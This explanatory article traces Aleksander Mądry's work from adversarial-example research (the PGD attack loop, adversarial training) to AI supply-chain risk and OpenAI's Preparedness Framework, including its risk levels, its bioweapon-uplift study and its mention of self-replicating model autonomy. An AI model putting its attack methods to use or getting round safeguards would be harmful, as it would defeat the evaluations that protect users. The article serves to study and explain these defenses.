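# How Aleksander Mądry's view of AI risk moved from reliability to catastrophic preparedness

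## Brittle models and adversarial examples, 2017 to 2022

Aleksander Mądry is a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studies why machine-learning models fail when someone makes small, deliberate changes to their inputs. He comes from Wrocław, Poland, where he studied physics and computer science. He completed a PhD at MIT in 2011 with a thesis on graph algorithms, spent a year at Microsoft Research and three years teaching at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, and returned to MIT in 2015. He began working on machine learning only after his return, according to *Doing machine learning the right way*, a March 2020 profile by MIT News. By then he and colleagues had founded the MIT Center for Deployable Machine Learning, which works towards AI that is robust, reliable and safe enough for real use, according to MIT CSAIL, the university's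 computer science and AI laboratory. The witness biography that the U.S. Congress (2023) published for a March 2023 hearing lists him as the center's director and co-lead of MIT's AI Policy Forum. At that hearing he warned about chatbots and the companies behind them, and seven months later he was leading a team on catastrophic risk at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

### How a small change flips an answer

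A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns a label, such as "pig". It contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training means running the program on labelled examples and nudging the parameters to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the answers are. Engineers then measure accuracy on a test set of examples that they held back from training but drew from the same source.

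The data a model receives in use rarely come from quite the same source as its training data. A hospital changes how it reports patient records, or a car drives in weather that its training footage lacked. Researchers call this difference distribution shift. Mądry thought the field took it too lightly. His talk *Robustness and Interpretability*, which opened an MIT symposium in November 2018, included a slide on this point titled "The Big Lie of (Supervised) ML".

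An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. In Mądry's standard illustration, an image classifier gives 91% confidence that a photograph shows a pig. Someone then adds a very faint pattern, which looks like static but is not random, and the classifier gives 99% confidence that the photograph shows an airliner. To a person, the two photographs look the same.

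A simple image classifier might multiply each of 1,000 inputs by a weight, add up the results and answer "pig" if the total is above zero. Say every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and one photograph gives a total of 0.5. An attacker can lower the total by moving each input by 0.06, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. Each move subtracts 0.01 × 0.06 = 0.0006, so all 1,000 together subtract 0.6. The total falls to −0.1 and the answer flips. If the directions were random, most of the moves would cancel and the total would typically shift by about 0.02. With more inputs, the attacker can use smaller moves. For 10,000 inputs, with weights of the same size and the same starting total, just over 0.005 per input is enough. Deep neural networks are not linear like this classifier, but over short distances they often behave almost as if they were.

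### Training against the worst case

By 2017 researchers had proposed a good many defences, and new attacks had got round most of them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, began instead by writing down what a defence ought to guarantee. Ordinary training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss. Their objective puts an attacker inside the average:

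min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and L the loss. The attacker adds a change δ to the input, and S is the set of changes the researcher decides to allow. In this paper, S contains every change that moves no pixel by more than a limit ε. The inner "max" gives the loss under the most damaging allowed change. E averages that loss over inputs from the data distribution, and the outer "min" means choosing the parameters that make this average as small as possible. If the average is close to zero, almost no change in S fools the model, whatever method the attacker uses. This guarantee doesn't cover changes outside S, such as rotating the picture by a few degrees.

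Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large neural network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which runs as a loop:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute, for each pixel, whether raising its value would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every pixel one small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Where a pixel has moved further than ε from its original value, pull it back to the limit.
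5. Repeat from the second step, 40 times for the simpler dataset below and 7 times for the harder one.

The training program then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered image, keeping its original label, and runs a new attack on the next images. This method, called adversarial training, trains a model on the worst small changes to its inputs that an attack can find.

This approach depends on PGD finding the worst change or something close to it. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended in many different places, but the loss was nearly always the same, with no outliers. They conjectured that a model that withstands PGD will withstand any attack that uses gradients, the pixel-by-pixel slopes in the loop's second step. The experiment is good evidence for this but doesn't prove it. In *Adversarial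 Robustness via Optimization Lens*, a 2017 talk at Stanford, Mądry acknowledged that much better attacks might exist that are hard to find using gradients.

They tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The last column gives accuracy under the strongest attack they tried.

| Dataset | Limit ε per pixel | Ordinary training, clean images | Adversarial training, clean images | Adversarial training, under attack |
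|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1 | 99.2% | 98.8% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 | 95.2% | 87.3% | 45.8% |

For comparison, the ordinary MNIST network's accuracy dropped to 6.4% under a much weaker single-step attack. Network size also affected robustness. Small networks trained with PGD ended up giving the same answer to every image, and for CIFAR-10 the researchers made the network's layers ten times wider. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 robustness "still far from satisfactory", but they ended with the hope that robust models "may be within current reach".

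The table also shows that adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean photographs from 95.2% to 87.3%. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, again including Mądry, constructed a case in which neither more data nor a better method can close such a gap.

In their example, the correct label is +1 or −1, and the classifier sees one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature is also +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. Each weak feature is a noisy number whose mean is shifted very slightly towards the label. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean shifted by 0.03 and a standard deviation of 1. Any one of them is nearly useless, but their average has the same sign as the label more than 99% of the time, so ordinary training will produce a classifier that relies on it. An attacker who can change every feature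 by 0.06 can shift each weak feature's mean to 0.03 in the opposite direction. The average then has the wrong sign more than 99% of the time, while the strong feature hardly changes.

They proved that if the error rate on clean data is at most e, accuracy under attack is at most e × p/(1 − p), where p is the reliability of the strong feature. With p at 95% the multiplier is 19, so a classifier with 99% accuracy on clean data has at most 19% accuracy under attack. On clean data the strong feature contradicts the weak ones in about 5% of cases, and a classifier with a 1% error rate must follow the weak ones in at least four fifths of those. The attacker changes the weak features in the other 95% of cases so that they look the same, and the classifier then gets most of them wrong. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without an attacker.

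The researchers designed this distribution to produce the conflict, so it does not prove that photographs behave the same way. Their experiments on real images suggest that the conflict may occur there too. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean data when models were trained on the full training sets, although it raised accuracy when there were few training examples, most clearly on MNIST. Tsipras and colleagues also found a benefit. The pixels that most affected a robust model's answer traced shapes that a person would recognise, which was much less true of ordinary models.

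### Useful patterns that people cannot see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar, Mądry and colleagues devised an experiment to test whether real photographs contain many weak but useful signals. They defined a feature as any number computed from an input. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does so after the worst allowed change to the input. Useful features that fail the second condition are called non-robust. They help a model classify ordinary data, but an attacker can alter the input so that they indicate the wrong label.

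The experiment began with an ordinary classifier for CIFAR-10. The researchers took a training photograph, say of a dog, and picked another class, say cat. They altered the photograph slightly until the classifier identified it as a cat, then labeled it "cat", although it still looked like a dog to people. They did this to the whole training set, trained a new classifier on the result, and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

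A person taught with such a collection would learn that dogs are called cats. The new classifier correctly labelled 63.3% of normal photographs when the researchers had picked the false labels at random, and 43.7% when they had used a fixed rule that gave every dog the same wrong label. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original data gave 95.3%. The 43.7% result is the stronger evidence because, under the fixed rule, the visible shape of the dog consistently points to a wrong answer, so a classifier that had learned from shapes would do worse than guessing. The classifier must therefore have learned from the faint alterations, which must resemble patterns found in real photographs of cats.

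On this account, an adversarial example exploits a real pattern in the data that people don't notice. This also explains why an adversarial example made for one model often fools another trained separately, since both have learned the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse test, rebuilding the training images to keep, as far as possible, only the features that an adversarially trained model used. Ordinary training on those images produced a fairly robust classifier.

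Preetum Nakkiran, a researcher at Harvard and OpenAI, objected in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019) that this explained only some adversarial examples. Nakkiran designed an attack that pushes one classifier towards the wrong answer while keeping ten others on the right one. One version fooled its target 98.6% of the time but a newly trained classifier only 0.8% of the time, whereas ordinary PGD fooled the new classifier 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with these images, accuracy on normal photographs was 2.5%, compared with 23.7% for PGD images. So some adversarial examples contain nothing useful to learn and are defects of a single model.

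Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accepted the result. They said they had meant only that enough adversarial examples come from useful features for the problem to remain after ordinary defects are fixed, not that all of them do. They added that Nakkiran's images, which don't fool other models and are no use for training them, fit their explanation of why attacks transfer between models. This reply defends their argument better than it defends their original title, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They also agreed with other commenters that tiny pixel changes are a very small part of what a model should withstand.

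Making a model more robust by discouraging it from using shortcuts still often reduces its accuracy on data like its training data, according to *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026). Researchers still disagree about what causes adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes them to superposition, in which a network packs more features into its neurons than it has neurons.

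### What Mądry meant by risk

Drawing on this work, Mądry said publicly that companies were deploying systems before anyone could depend on them. Mądry opened the 2017 Stanford talk by asking whether one can trust a deep learning model. In a December 2018 interview for MIT News' *3Q*, Mądry said that researchers had until recently struggled to get even decent average performance, and that the next challenge was worst-case performance in uses such as self-driving cars and software that filters malicious content. Mądry also repeated a colleague's example of a sceptical radiologist who had found widespread errors in the diagnostic labels of a large public database of chest X-rays.

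In *Adversarial Robustness*, a 2018 tutorial, Mądry and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University gave developers three mock commandments. They should not train on data they don't fully trust, since an attacker may have planted something in it. They should not let anyone use their model, or even see its outputs, unless they trust that person completely, because people can copy the model or probe it for weaknesses. And they should not fully trust its predictions. Taken literally, the second commandment would rule out most commercial AI products. Mądry did not oppose AI, however, and at the 2018 symposium he compared it to a sharp knife that people had yet to learn to handle. According to the 2020 profile, he wanted machine learning in cars and health care, but said that "we don't understand enough to have sufficient confidence in it" for such uses. He also worried that people sometimes underestimate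 the harm it may do to society.

These slides and interviews contain nothing about superintelligence, human extinction or any other long-term danger from AI. That is weak evidence of what Mądry believed, since the occasions were mostly technical and slides leave out what a speaker adds aloud. The nearest exception is the phrase "ML Alignment", which appears without explanation after "Security" and "Safety" in both 2018 slide decks as a reason to care about brittleness. Many people who worry about advanced AI use "alignment" for the problem of making such systems pursue the goals their makers intend, and Mądry may have had that in mind. But when Engstrom and colleagues described their work in 2019 as being about "human-alignment", they meant the narrower question of whether models rely on the same features of an image as people do.

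The explicit link to advanced AI came from a funder, Open Philanthropy. It recommended $1.43 million over three years for Mądry's robustness research as a way to improve AI safety, and filed the grant under potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence. The grant does not establish that Mądry shared the funder's reasoning.

Mądry's worries changed little. *Robust ML*, a keynote whose slides cite research from 2023, names adversarial examples, tampering with training data and distribution shift as the failures that concerned Mądry most. But Mądry now argued for monitoring and auditing models instead of certifying them, because nobody can list in advance every change a model should withstand.

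## The AI supply chain and the concentration of power, 2023

On 8 March 2023, just over three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a subcommittee of the U.S. House of Representatives held a hearing on advances in AI. Mądry submitted the *Written Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (2023), then answered questions alongside three other witnesses, including the former Google executive Eric Schmidt. The transcript is the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *Advances in AI* (2023).

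Mądry's written list of risks began with the weaknesses he had studied for years. Large language models still failed under distribution shift, and users could still manipulate them, now with carefully worded requests. Asked whether a pound of feathers or two pounds of gold weighs more, ChatGPT answered that they weigh the same, probably because its training data contained many copies of the familiar version of the riddle, with a pound of each. He then listed bias, which models pick up from their data and their designers, and the use of AI to make fake media, harass others or send phishing messages. At the hearing, he added that AI undermines accountability.

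He judged these risks "very real" but "manageable", because researchers had already identified and studied many of them. That is a modest basis for optimism, and a page earlier he had written that even experts had "a very poor understanding" of the extent of the reliability problems.

He also warned against treating AI systems as human. ChatGPT had answered that no country's name begins with V, and confirmed this when asked. People tend to believe such answers because they sound like they come from a person who knows. Lawmakers might make the same mistake with rules that require whoever makes a decision to explain it, and think they could simply ask a chatbot for its reasons. Mądry called this misguided, since even experts do not know why ChatGPT gives the answers it does.

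### Few base models, many products

The rest of his testimony concerned how companies build AI products out of other companies' AI. A base model is a large general model that others build on, such as GPT, the model behind ChatGPT. Mądry cited estimates that ChatGPT had cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and run, and he expected the next generation to cost much more. An employer that wants software to sort job applications cannot spend that much, and neither can the firms that sell such software. Instead, the employer will buy a hiring tool from a firm that combines other firms' products for summarising CVs or transcribing interviews, and those products will run on a base model.

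Mądry called these layers the AI supply chain, with base models upstream and finished products downstream. He expected very few companies to compete upstream, where costs are enormous, and a huge variety of products downstream, where a start-up can use a base model's abilities cheaply. He wrote that more than 900 organisations were already using OpenAI's base models.

One danger is that a flaw in an upstream AI system spreads to every system built on it. Mądry imagined a base model whose hidden bias makes a hiring tool rate applicants from one high school lower. If many employers use tools with the same flaw, those applicants will struggle to find any job.

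To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose five employers each use a hiring tool that wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants. If the tools make their errors independently, a qualified person who applies to all five has a 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, chance of being rejected by every one. If the tools all inherit the same errors from a shared base model, the chance is 1 in 10.

| Wrongly rejected by | Independent errors | One shared error |
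|---|---|---|
| No employer | 59,049 people | 90,000 people |
| One to four employers | 40,950 people | 0 people |
| All five employers | 1 person | 10,000 people |

Each employer wrongly rejects 10,000 people in both cases, so an auditor who tested the tools one at a time would find the same error rate and miss the difference. Real tools would fall between the two columns. Even if the base model caused only half of each tool's errors, about 1 applicant in 20 would be wrongly rejected by every employer.

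Mądry had other shared failures in mind. Financial firms that rely on the same language model for their analysis might buy and sell at the same time. And if a base model suddenly went offline, the products built on it could stop working.

Responsibility also becomes hard to assign. Suppose the federal agency that enforces job discrimination laws finds that the employer's AI hiring policy discriminates. The fault might lie with the employer, the firm that sold the tool, whoever assembled its data or the developer of the base model. Mądry warned that the whole system could fail even if every company involved had met its legal duty of care.

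His last point was that the supply chain would determine who controls "where, when, and how AI is used". He said this would matter for society, geopolitics and national security, but he gave it only a short paragraph and did not describe how companies might use that control.

Conventional software also comes in layers, and it works well that way. Mądry gave three technical reasons why AI does not:

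- AI systems are not modular. Connecting two of them can change how each behaves in unpredictable ways, so tests of the separate parts may say little about the whole.
- Their data may overlap without anyone knowing. An employer might take agreement between two screening tools as confirmation, for example, when both tools learned from the same records.
- They come without performance guarantees. A firm that builds on a base model has no firm promise from its supplier to pass on to its own customers.

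The third reason follows from his earlier research, which showed how hard it is to guarantee the behaviour of even one small image classifier.

### The argument after the hearing

A few weeks later, Mądry and five co-authors (four computer scientists and the economist Luis Videgaray) began publishing essays on the subject. In the first, *On AI Deployment* (2023), Cen, Hopkins and colleagues complained that people debated what AI could do but paid much less attention to who was deploying it and how. The third essay, which Mądry also co-wrote, was more cautious about concentration than his testimony, concluding only that nobody could yet rule out a monopoly or a few dominant firms upstream.

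His co-authors wrote the fourth essay, *Downstream AI products benefit (and suffer) from access to upstream AI* (Cen, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023), without him. It explained how upstream firms could use their power. A dominant supplier could raise prices until it captured most of its customers' profits, favour some customers over others, or launch its own product and drive them out. It could also write terms of service that push legal liability onto downstream companies. They acknowledged the counterargument that developers such as Google and OpenAI had no technical advantage big enough to hold off free, open-source models, but doubted that open-source developers could keep up once the leading companies stopped sharing their models.

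Mądry returned to the subject in a technical paper with Aspen Hopkins, Sarah Cen, Isabella Struckman, Andrew Ilyas and Videgaray. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen et al., 2025) represents the supply chain as a graph, with a point for each model or dataset and an arrow from each component to whatever uses it. It then proves two results about what happens along the arrows.

The first concerns explanations. Suppose the law requires an employer to explain why its tool rejected someone. One common method changes the application slightly, many times over, and estimates how much each detail raises or lowers the score. This can take hundreds or thousands of queries to each model, which makes it expensive to run on models that belong to other companies. The employer therefore explains only its own model and combines the result with explanations from its suppliers, using the chain rule of calculus.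 Every explanation contains some estimation error, and the multiplication carries those errors forward. For a line of d models, the expected squared error in the final explanation is at most

C₃^(d−1) × e + C₄ × (1 + C₃ + … + C₃^(d−2))

Here e is the expected squared error in the explanation of the model furthest upstream. C₃ and C₄ are constants that depend on the size and sensitivity of the models and the noise in the estimates. With made-up values of 2 for C₃ and 1 for both e and C₄, the limit is 3 for two models, 31 for five and 1,023 for ten. The limit grows exponentially only when C₃ is above 1, and the proof assumes that the errors at each stage are random and independent of those upstream.

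Hopkins and colleagues also ran simulations with small neural networks and artificial data. As the supply chains grew longer and wider, the combined explanations differed more from those that someone with access to every model would get. A person who followed the combined explanation would also have to change more about their application to reverse a rejection. The simulations support the theorem, but they can't show how large the errors are in commercial products.

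The second result changes something Mądry had told Congress. In 2023 he wrote that downstream systems would "likely inherit" a base model's bias. The 2025 paper considers a base model that its developer has trained to be fair in some specified way, for instance by making its output nearly independent of an applicant's sex. A downstream developer then fine-tunes the model, meaning that it trains the model further for its own purpose, and has a fairness goal of its own. In a simplified version of fine-tuning, which only reweights features that the base model has already learned, the authors proved that

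C₅ × (ε_v / ε_p) ≤ ‖r‖ ≤ C₆ × η_v

The term ε_p measures how much the base model's output still depends on the protected attribute, and ε_v measures the same for the downstream model. The size of the new weights is ‖r‖, and η_v measures how far the downstream model falls short of its own goal. Undoing the upstream constraint makes ε_v large, which forces ‖r‖ up, but a strict downstream goal keeps η_v small, which holds ‖r‖ down. So the downstream model doesn't have to inherit the constraint, but the constraint still limits what its developer can achieve.

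To test this, the researchers trained more than 10,000 image classifiers to tell land birds from water birds, with the photograph's background as the protected attribute. The stricter the fairness rule in the base model, the more accuracy the downstream models lost for a given level of fairness. The upstream rule also affected this trade-off more than the downstream developer's rule did. Hopkins and colleagues expect any upstream design choice to have such effects, so they did not conclude that base models should ignore fairness.

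Despite this correction, the hiring example still holds when nobody has noticed the bias, as in Mądry's version, because a developer can deliberately undo a bias only if it knows about it. The 1-in-10 figure remains the extreme case, in which every employer's tool passes on the error in full.

Otherwise the paper mostly repeats the 2023 argument, including the points about modularity and hidden overlaps. It adds that text from a model's products may end up in its later training data, which could make the models' writing more alike. Hopkins and colleagues take a milder tone, though, calling supply chains "not inherently harmful" and a sign of healthy industry growth. They mention concentrated market power as a possibility but do not measure it.

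That part of the argument needs data on which organisations depend on which others. Researchers have only begun to collect it. In a May 2025 talk, *AI Supply Chains*, Cen (2025) described a tool her Stanford team was building to map these relationships from public records. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), which follows the links between organisations up to May 2026, still describes them as poorly understood. It repeats the warning that whoever controls resources at the top of the chain can set prices and influence the risks further down.

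### Mace's question about humanity's existence

At the 2023 hearing the subcommittee's chair, Nancy Mace, asked Mądry whether AI could endanger "humanity's existence" or whether that was just science fiction. He replied that it depended on what one counted as catastrophic risk. He was "not too worried" about a Terminator-style scenario, which Schmidt had dismissed a few minutes earlier. He worried about a risk that was "more mundane" but very corrosive. He said algorithms already determined what people saw on social media, in ways that were neither transparent nor aligned with society's goals, and companies might now develop chatbots in the same way, to maximise profit and gain as many users as possible. When Mace suggested that this would be like social media on steroids, he agreed, and added that children might learn to trust ChatGPT instead of learning to reason.

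Mądry expressed concern about a catastrophic scenario later in the same hearing, although this exchange alone suggests that he considered catastrophe a distraction. Schmidt had described a future war between North Korea and the United States that begins and ends within a millisecond, too fast for any human to make a decision. When Representative Tim Burchett then asked about the risks of AI, Mądry listed unreliability and how much AI systems learn about people, then said of Schmidt's scenario, "I'm actually really worried about that." He was concerned less about the war itself than about the preparations for it, in which something could go wrong at a speed where people have no good way to make the systems safe.

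The scenario came from Schmidt, and Mądry spent only a few sentences on it. But an accident with automated weapons could kill a great many people without any machine turning against its makers. It also fits Mądry's long-standing concern with systems that work most of the time and fail without warning. His answer to Mace therefore shows only that he doubted the kind of catastrophe shown in films.

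### Questions first, then rules

Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, pointed out that Congress had barely regulated social media and asked why AI would be different. Mądry called regulation "a very important tool" but advised against rushing it, partly because even hurried rules might not keep up with AI. He said government should start by asking companies what they are building and why, what objectives their algorithms have, how anyone will know whether those objectives are met, and how the public can influence them. Above all, he said, government could not "abdicate AI to the big tech", whose priorities differ from its own. Connolly doubted that Washington would act quickly, and Mądry said this was what worried him.

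His caution about rules fits his supply-chain argument. He had written that policies that overlook the supply chain's complexity "seem destined for failure". But a company can answer officials' questions without changing anything, and dependence on a few base models could grow while officials wait for answers. He also wanted government to use and develop AI itself. He told Representative Ro Khanna that Silicon Valley would do a great job, but that the country should not leave a strategically important technology to it alone. He thought bureaucracy was crippling the Defense Department's efforts to adopt AI.

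Three months later, he proposed specific rules. On 13 June 2023 he gave evidence to a Senate subcommittee on human rights, with a second *Written Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (2023). It mentions "an existential risk" once, in a list of dangers that others had already discussed, and then turns to one he found especially urgent, the damage AI could do to democratic decision-making. He described a program that poses as an online "friend", chatting about sport and films and occasionally adding political commentary. One person could run a whole campaign with such programs, without having to persuade any human volunteers to join.

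Mądry suggested requiring companies to label AI-generated content that reaches consumers. He also suggested a system based on money-laundering law, in which providers of sufficiently capable AI would identify their clients, watch for suspicious activity and report it to agencies such as the FBI. He wanted incentives or mandates to spread tools that show where content came from, though he warned that no such tool would be foolproof. None of these proposals would reduce the market power that had concerned him in March.

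Mądry disclosed in a footnote on the first page of the statement that he had recently begun a leave from MIT, which he was spending at OpenAI, and that he was testifying in a personal capacity and as a member of the MIT faculty. OpenAI had developed the base model in his March example, so he now worked for one of the few upstream companies whose influence he had asked Congress to watch. He gave no reason for the move in the statement.

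## Preparedness at OpenAI, from October 2023 to July 2024

Mądry joined OpenAI between his two appearances before Congress in March and June 2023. His biography for the March appearance, *Dr. Aleksander Mądry, MIT* (2023), lists only university posts as current. In October, just before a British government summit on the most advanced AI models, OpenAI announced that he would lead a new team called Preparedness.

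In the announcement, *Frontier risk and preparedness*, OpenAI asked how dangerous its models would be if misused, now and in the future, how it could reliably monitor, predict and protect against dangerous abilities, and what thieves could do with stolen model weights. The team would track four kinds of catastrophic risk: persuasion tailored to individuals, cybersecurity, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) threats, and "autonomous replication and adaptation", in which a model copies itself and keeps itself running. By December the team had widened the last category to "model autonomy".

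In an update for the summit, OpenAI said it was creating the team because more capable models might make misuse more dangerous. This worry about what people do with models is consistent with Mądry's lack of concern, seven months earlier, about a Terminator-style scenario. Worry about model autonomy is less consistent with that view. Autonomy would help criminals run large-scale attacks, but a model that can copy itself could also do damage with no criminal involved.

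### Measurement, forecasts and paranoia

Mądry explained the team's method twice in December 2023. On 6 December he submitted the *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023) to a Senate forum on AI. He also gave a talk, *Preparedness @ OpenAI* (2023), to AI safety researchers at an event run by the non-profit FAR.AI.

Mądry told the Senate that he wanted discussion of catastrophic risk to move from hypothetical scenarios to "measurements and data-driven predictions". The main tool would be the capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something dangerous, even if no one has used it that way. In the talk, he called imagined scenarios extremely useful for widening the range of risks the team looked at. But the team then had to establish whether each risk was real or, more importantly, not real yet. He said that anyone who declares a risk not yet real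 had "better be very confident". He also admitted that the field had little science to go on, and agreed with an audience member who suggested a peer-reviewed conference.

The team needed to forecast dangerous abilities as well as measure them, because discovering an ability only after the model had it would be too late. Mądry gave the example that a new ability makes a model more worth stealing, so the company has to foresee the ability and improve its security beforehand. He also wanted to weigh benefits against risks, and to ask whether developing AI carefully was better than not developing it. He called this a calculus but did not say how to measure benefits and risks on the same scale.

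Mądry called his last principle "paranoia". Careful tests cover only the dangers that someone thought to test for, so the team would keep looking for "unknown unknowns", risks it did not yet realise it should track. One way to find them was iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of carefully releasing successively stronger models and learning from how people use them. Mądry argued that nobody sitting in a room could match the creativity of all of humanity. His argument is persuasive for harms that start small, but if a harm could be catastrophic the first time it occurs, a company can learn this way only if its tests before release have already ruled out the worst outcomes.

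The team also asked the public to identify plausible but overlooked dangers, and offered $25,000 in credit for OpenAI's models to each of the ten best entrants. Hundreds of people replied, and the winners described ways to cause a financial crisis, interfere with patients' medication and disrupt aircraft through their radio frequencies. But about 70% of entrants stressed persuasion, which the team was already tracking.

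### Four levels and two limits

On 18 December OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a 27-page document that ties measured risk levels to decisions about developing and releasing models. "We really need to have science," Mądry said in Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023). The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* notes that the framework resembles the "responsible scaling policy" that OpenAI's rival Anthropic had published in September.

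OpenAI defined catastrophic risk as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severe harm or death to many people. The definition includes existential risk but is much broader, and it gives no number for "many".

Each of the four categories has four levels. The table lists the levels for cybersecurity and what OpenAI may do with a model that is still at each level once its safeguards are in place.

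| Level | What the model can do | Release it? | Develop it further? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Help with side tasks such as translation, but not with the main steps of an attack | Yes | Yes |
| Medium | Make attackers much more productive, for example by halving the time that key steps take | Yes | Yes |
| High | Find valuable flaws in well-defended systems and show how to exploit them without human help, or carry out a whole attack from a detailed plan | No | Yes |
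| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in all software, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a goal | No | No |

OpenAI called its thresholds "speculative". The other categories follow the same pattern. For persuasion, Medium means a model's writing is about as convincing as a typical newspaper opinion piece, and Critical means it could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest. One sample test measures how much long conversations with a digital "friend" change people's political beliefs, comparing a model with a real person. Mądry had warned the Senate about such a program in June, though the document does not say who proposed the test.

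Every model gets two scores in each category. For the pre-mitigation score, the team tests versions without safeguards, including some it has trained specifically for the misuse in question. For the post-mitigation score, it runs the same tests with the safeguards in place. A high score in one category is enough to trigger the rules.

Suppose OpenAI is halfway through training a model. The effective computing power behind it has more than doubled since the last tests, so the team must test again. It trains a copy for hacking, gives it software tools, and finds that it can break into well-defended systems without help. The pre-mitigation score is therefore High. Two things follow once the chief executive accepts this finding:

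- OpenAI must tighten security, so that nobody can steal the model and use it without its safeguards.
- OpenAI may go on training the model but may not release it until safeguards bring the score down to Medium. They might include training it to refuse requests for attacks, or giving access only to trusted users.

The team then tests the protected version. OpenAI may release it if it scores Medium, but keeps it inside the company if it still scores High.

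In one of OpenAI's worked examples, a researcher finds a much better way of prompting the model, and the team forecasts that the model will reach Critical within six months. The team asks for an urgent review, and training towards that level must stop until safeguards can keep the post-mitigation score at High or below. OpenAI also needs dependable evidence that the model will not begin Critical-level tasks unless someone explicitly tells it to. Outside auditors then check the result, "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found".

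The decision to release a model depends most on its post-mitigation score, which is also easier to get wrong than the pre-mitigation score. Safeguards lower the score only if testers fail to get around them, but someone else may succeed. Mądry knew this problem well from his work on image classifiers. OpenAI promised to test the "worst known case", which leaves out attacks that nobody has found yet.

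### Who decides

The Preparedness team measures risk, and OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive chooses, decides what to do about it. The team sends a monthly report to the leadership, the board and a Safety Advisory Group of staff from across the company. The group's chair forwards recommendations to the leadership, which appoints the group's members and can act without consulting them. The board can reverse the leadership's decisions.

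At the FAR.AI talk, shortly before the document came out, an audience member objected that a group made up only of OpenAI employees has a selection bias. People who choose to work at OpenAI, and whom OpenAI hires, may share its assumptions about which risks are acceptable. The questioner asked whether academics or independent safety researchers could act as auditors. Mądry called it a good point and replied that the group existed to guide internal decisions and would not be the only source of advice, and that OpenAI was helping to build a community of outside testers and auditors. He said he disliked groupthink and accepted that a limited number of people with similar experiences would produce it, however brilliant they were.

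His answer addresses where the group gets its information but does not change who makes the decisions. The framework provides for independent audits, but the advisory group, the leadership or the board determines when they happen. An auditor checks whether the test results are sound, not whether OpenAI should release the model.

In June 2024 a group of current and former OpenAI employees made a broader criticism, reported in CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. They wrote that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could not change this. They were criticising the whole industry, but the Preparedness Framework is one such structure. OpenAI's best answer is the board's power to overrule the chief executive. That power had looked fragile in November 2023, when the board removed the chief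 executive, Sam Altman. He soon returned, and the company then overhauled the board. The leadership can also change the framework through the same process it uses for other decisions.

### A test with 100 people

In January 2024 the team published its first large experiment, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, with Mądry as the last of 13 authors. The team tested whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, helped people create a biological threat more than the internet already did.

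They recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. They randomly assigned half of each group to use the internet alone and the other half to use GPT-4 as well. The biologists assigned GPT-4 had a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the ordinary one. Everyone did five written research tasks under supervision. Specialists then scored the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

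| Average gain from GPT-4, on a 10-point scale | Biologists | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

GPT-4 did not make the answers more innovative, save time or make the tasks seem easier. None of the differences was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Without such a correction, 20 tests at the usual 5% level would produce one false alarm on average even if GPT-4 made no difference, so researchers who run 20 tests might require each to pass at 0.25%. In a footnote, the researchers acknowledged that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if they had tested only total accuracy.

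OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", but the study was too small to establish even that firmly. With 25 people in each group and a correction for 20 comparisons, a study is likely to detect only large effects, of about one standard deviation or more. The researchers acknowledged this limit and added that it is more important for a warning system to avoid missing a real danger than to avoid a false alarm, which is the reverse of the priority in standard significance tests.

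The participants also worked alone, for at most five hours, and with a version of GPT-4 that could not browse the web or run code. A patient group with better tools might have gained more. But the tasks measured only whether people could find information, and someone who has it still has to succeed in a laboratory. Walsh (2024) suggested in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the "mild uplift" conclusion might overstate the results.

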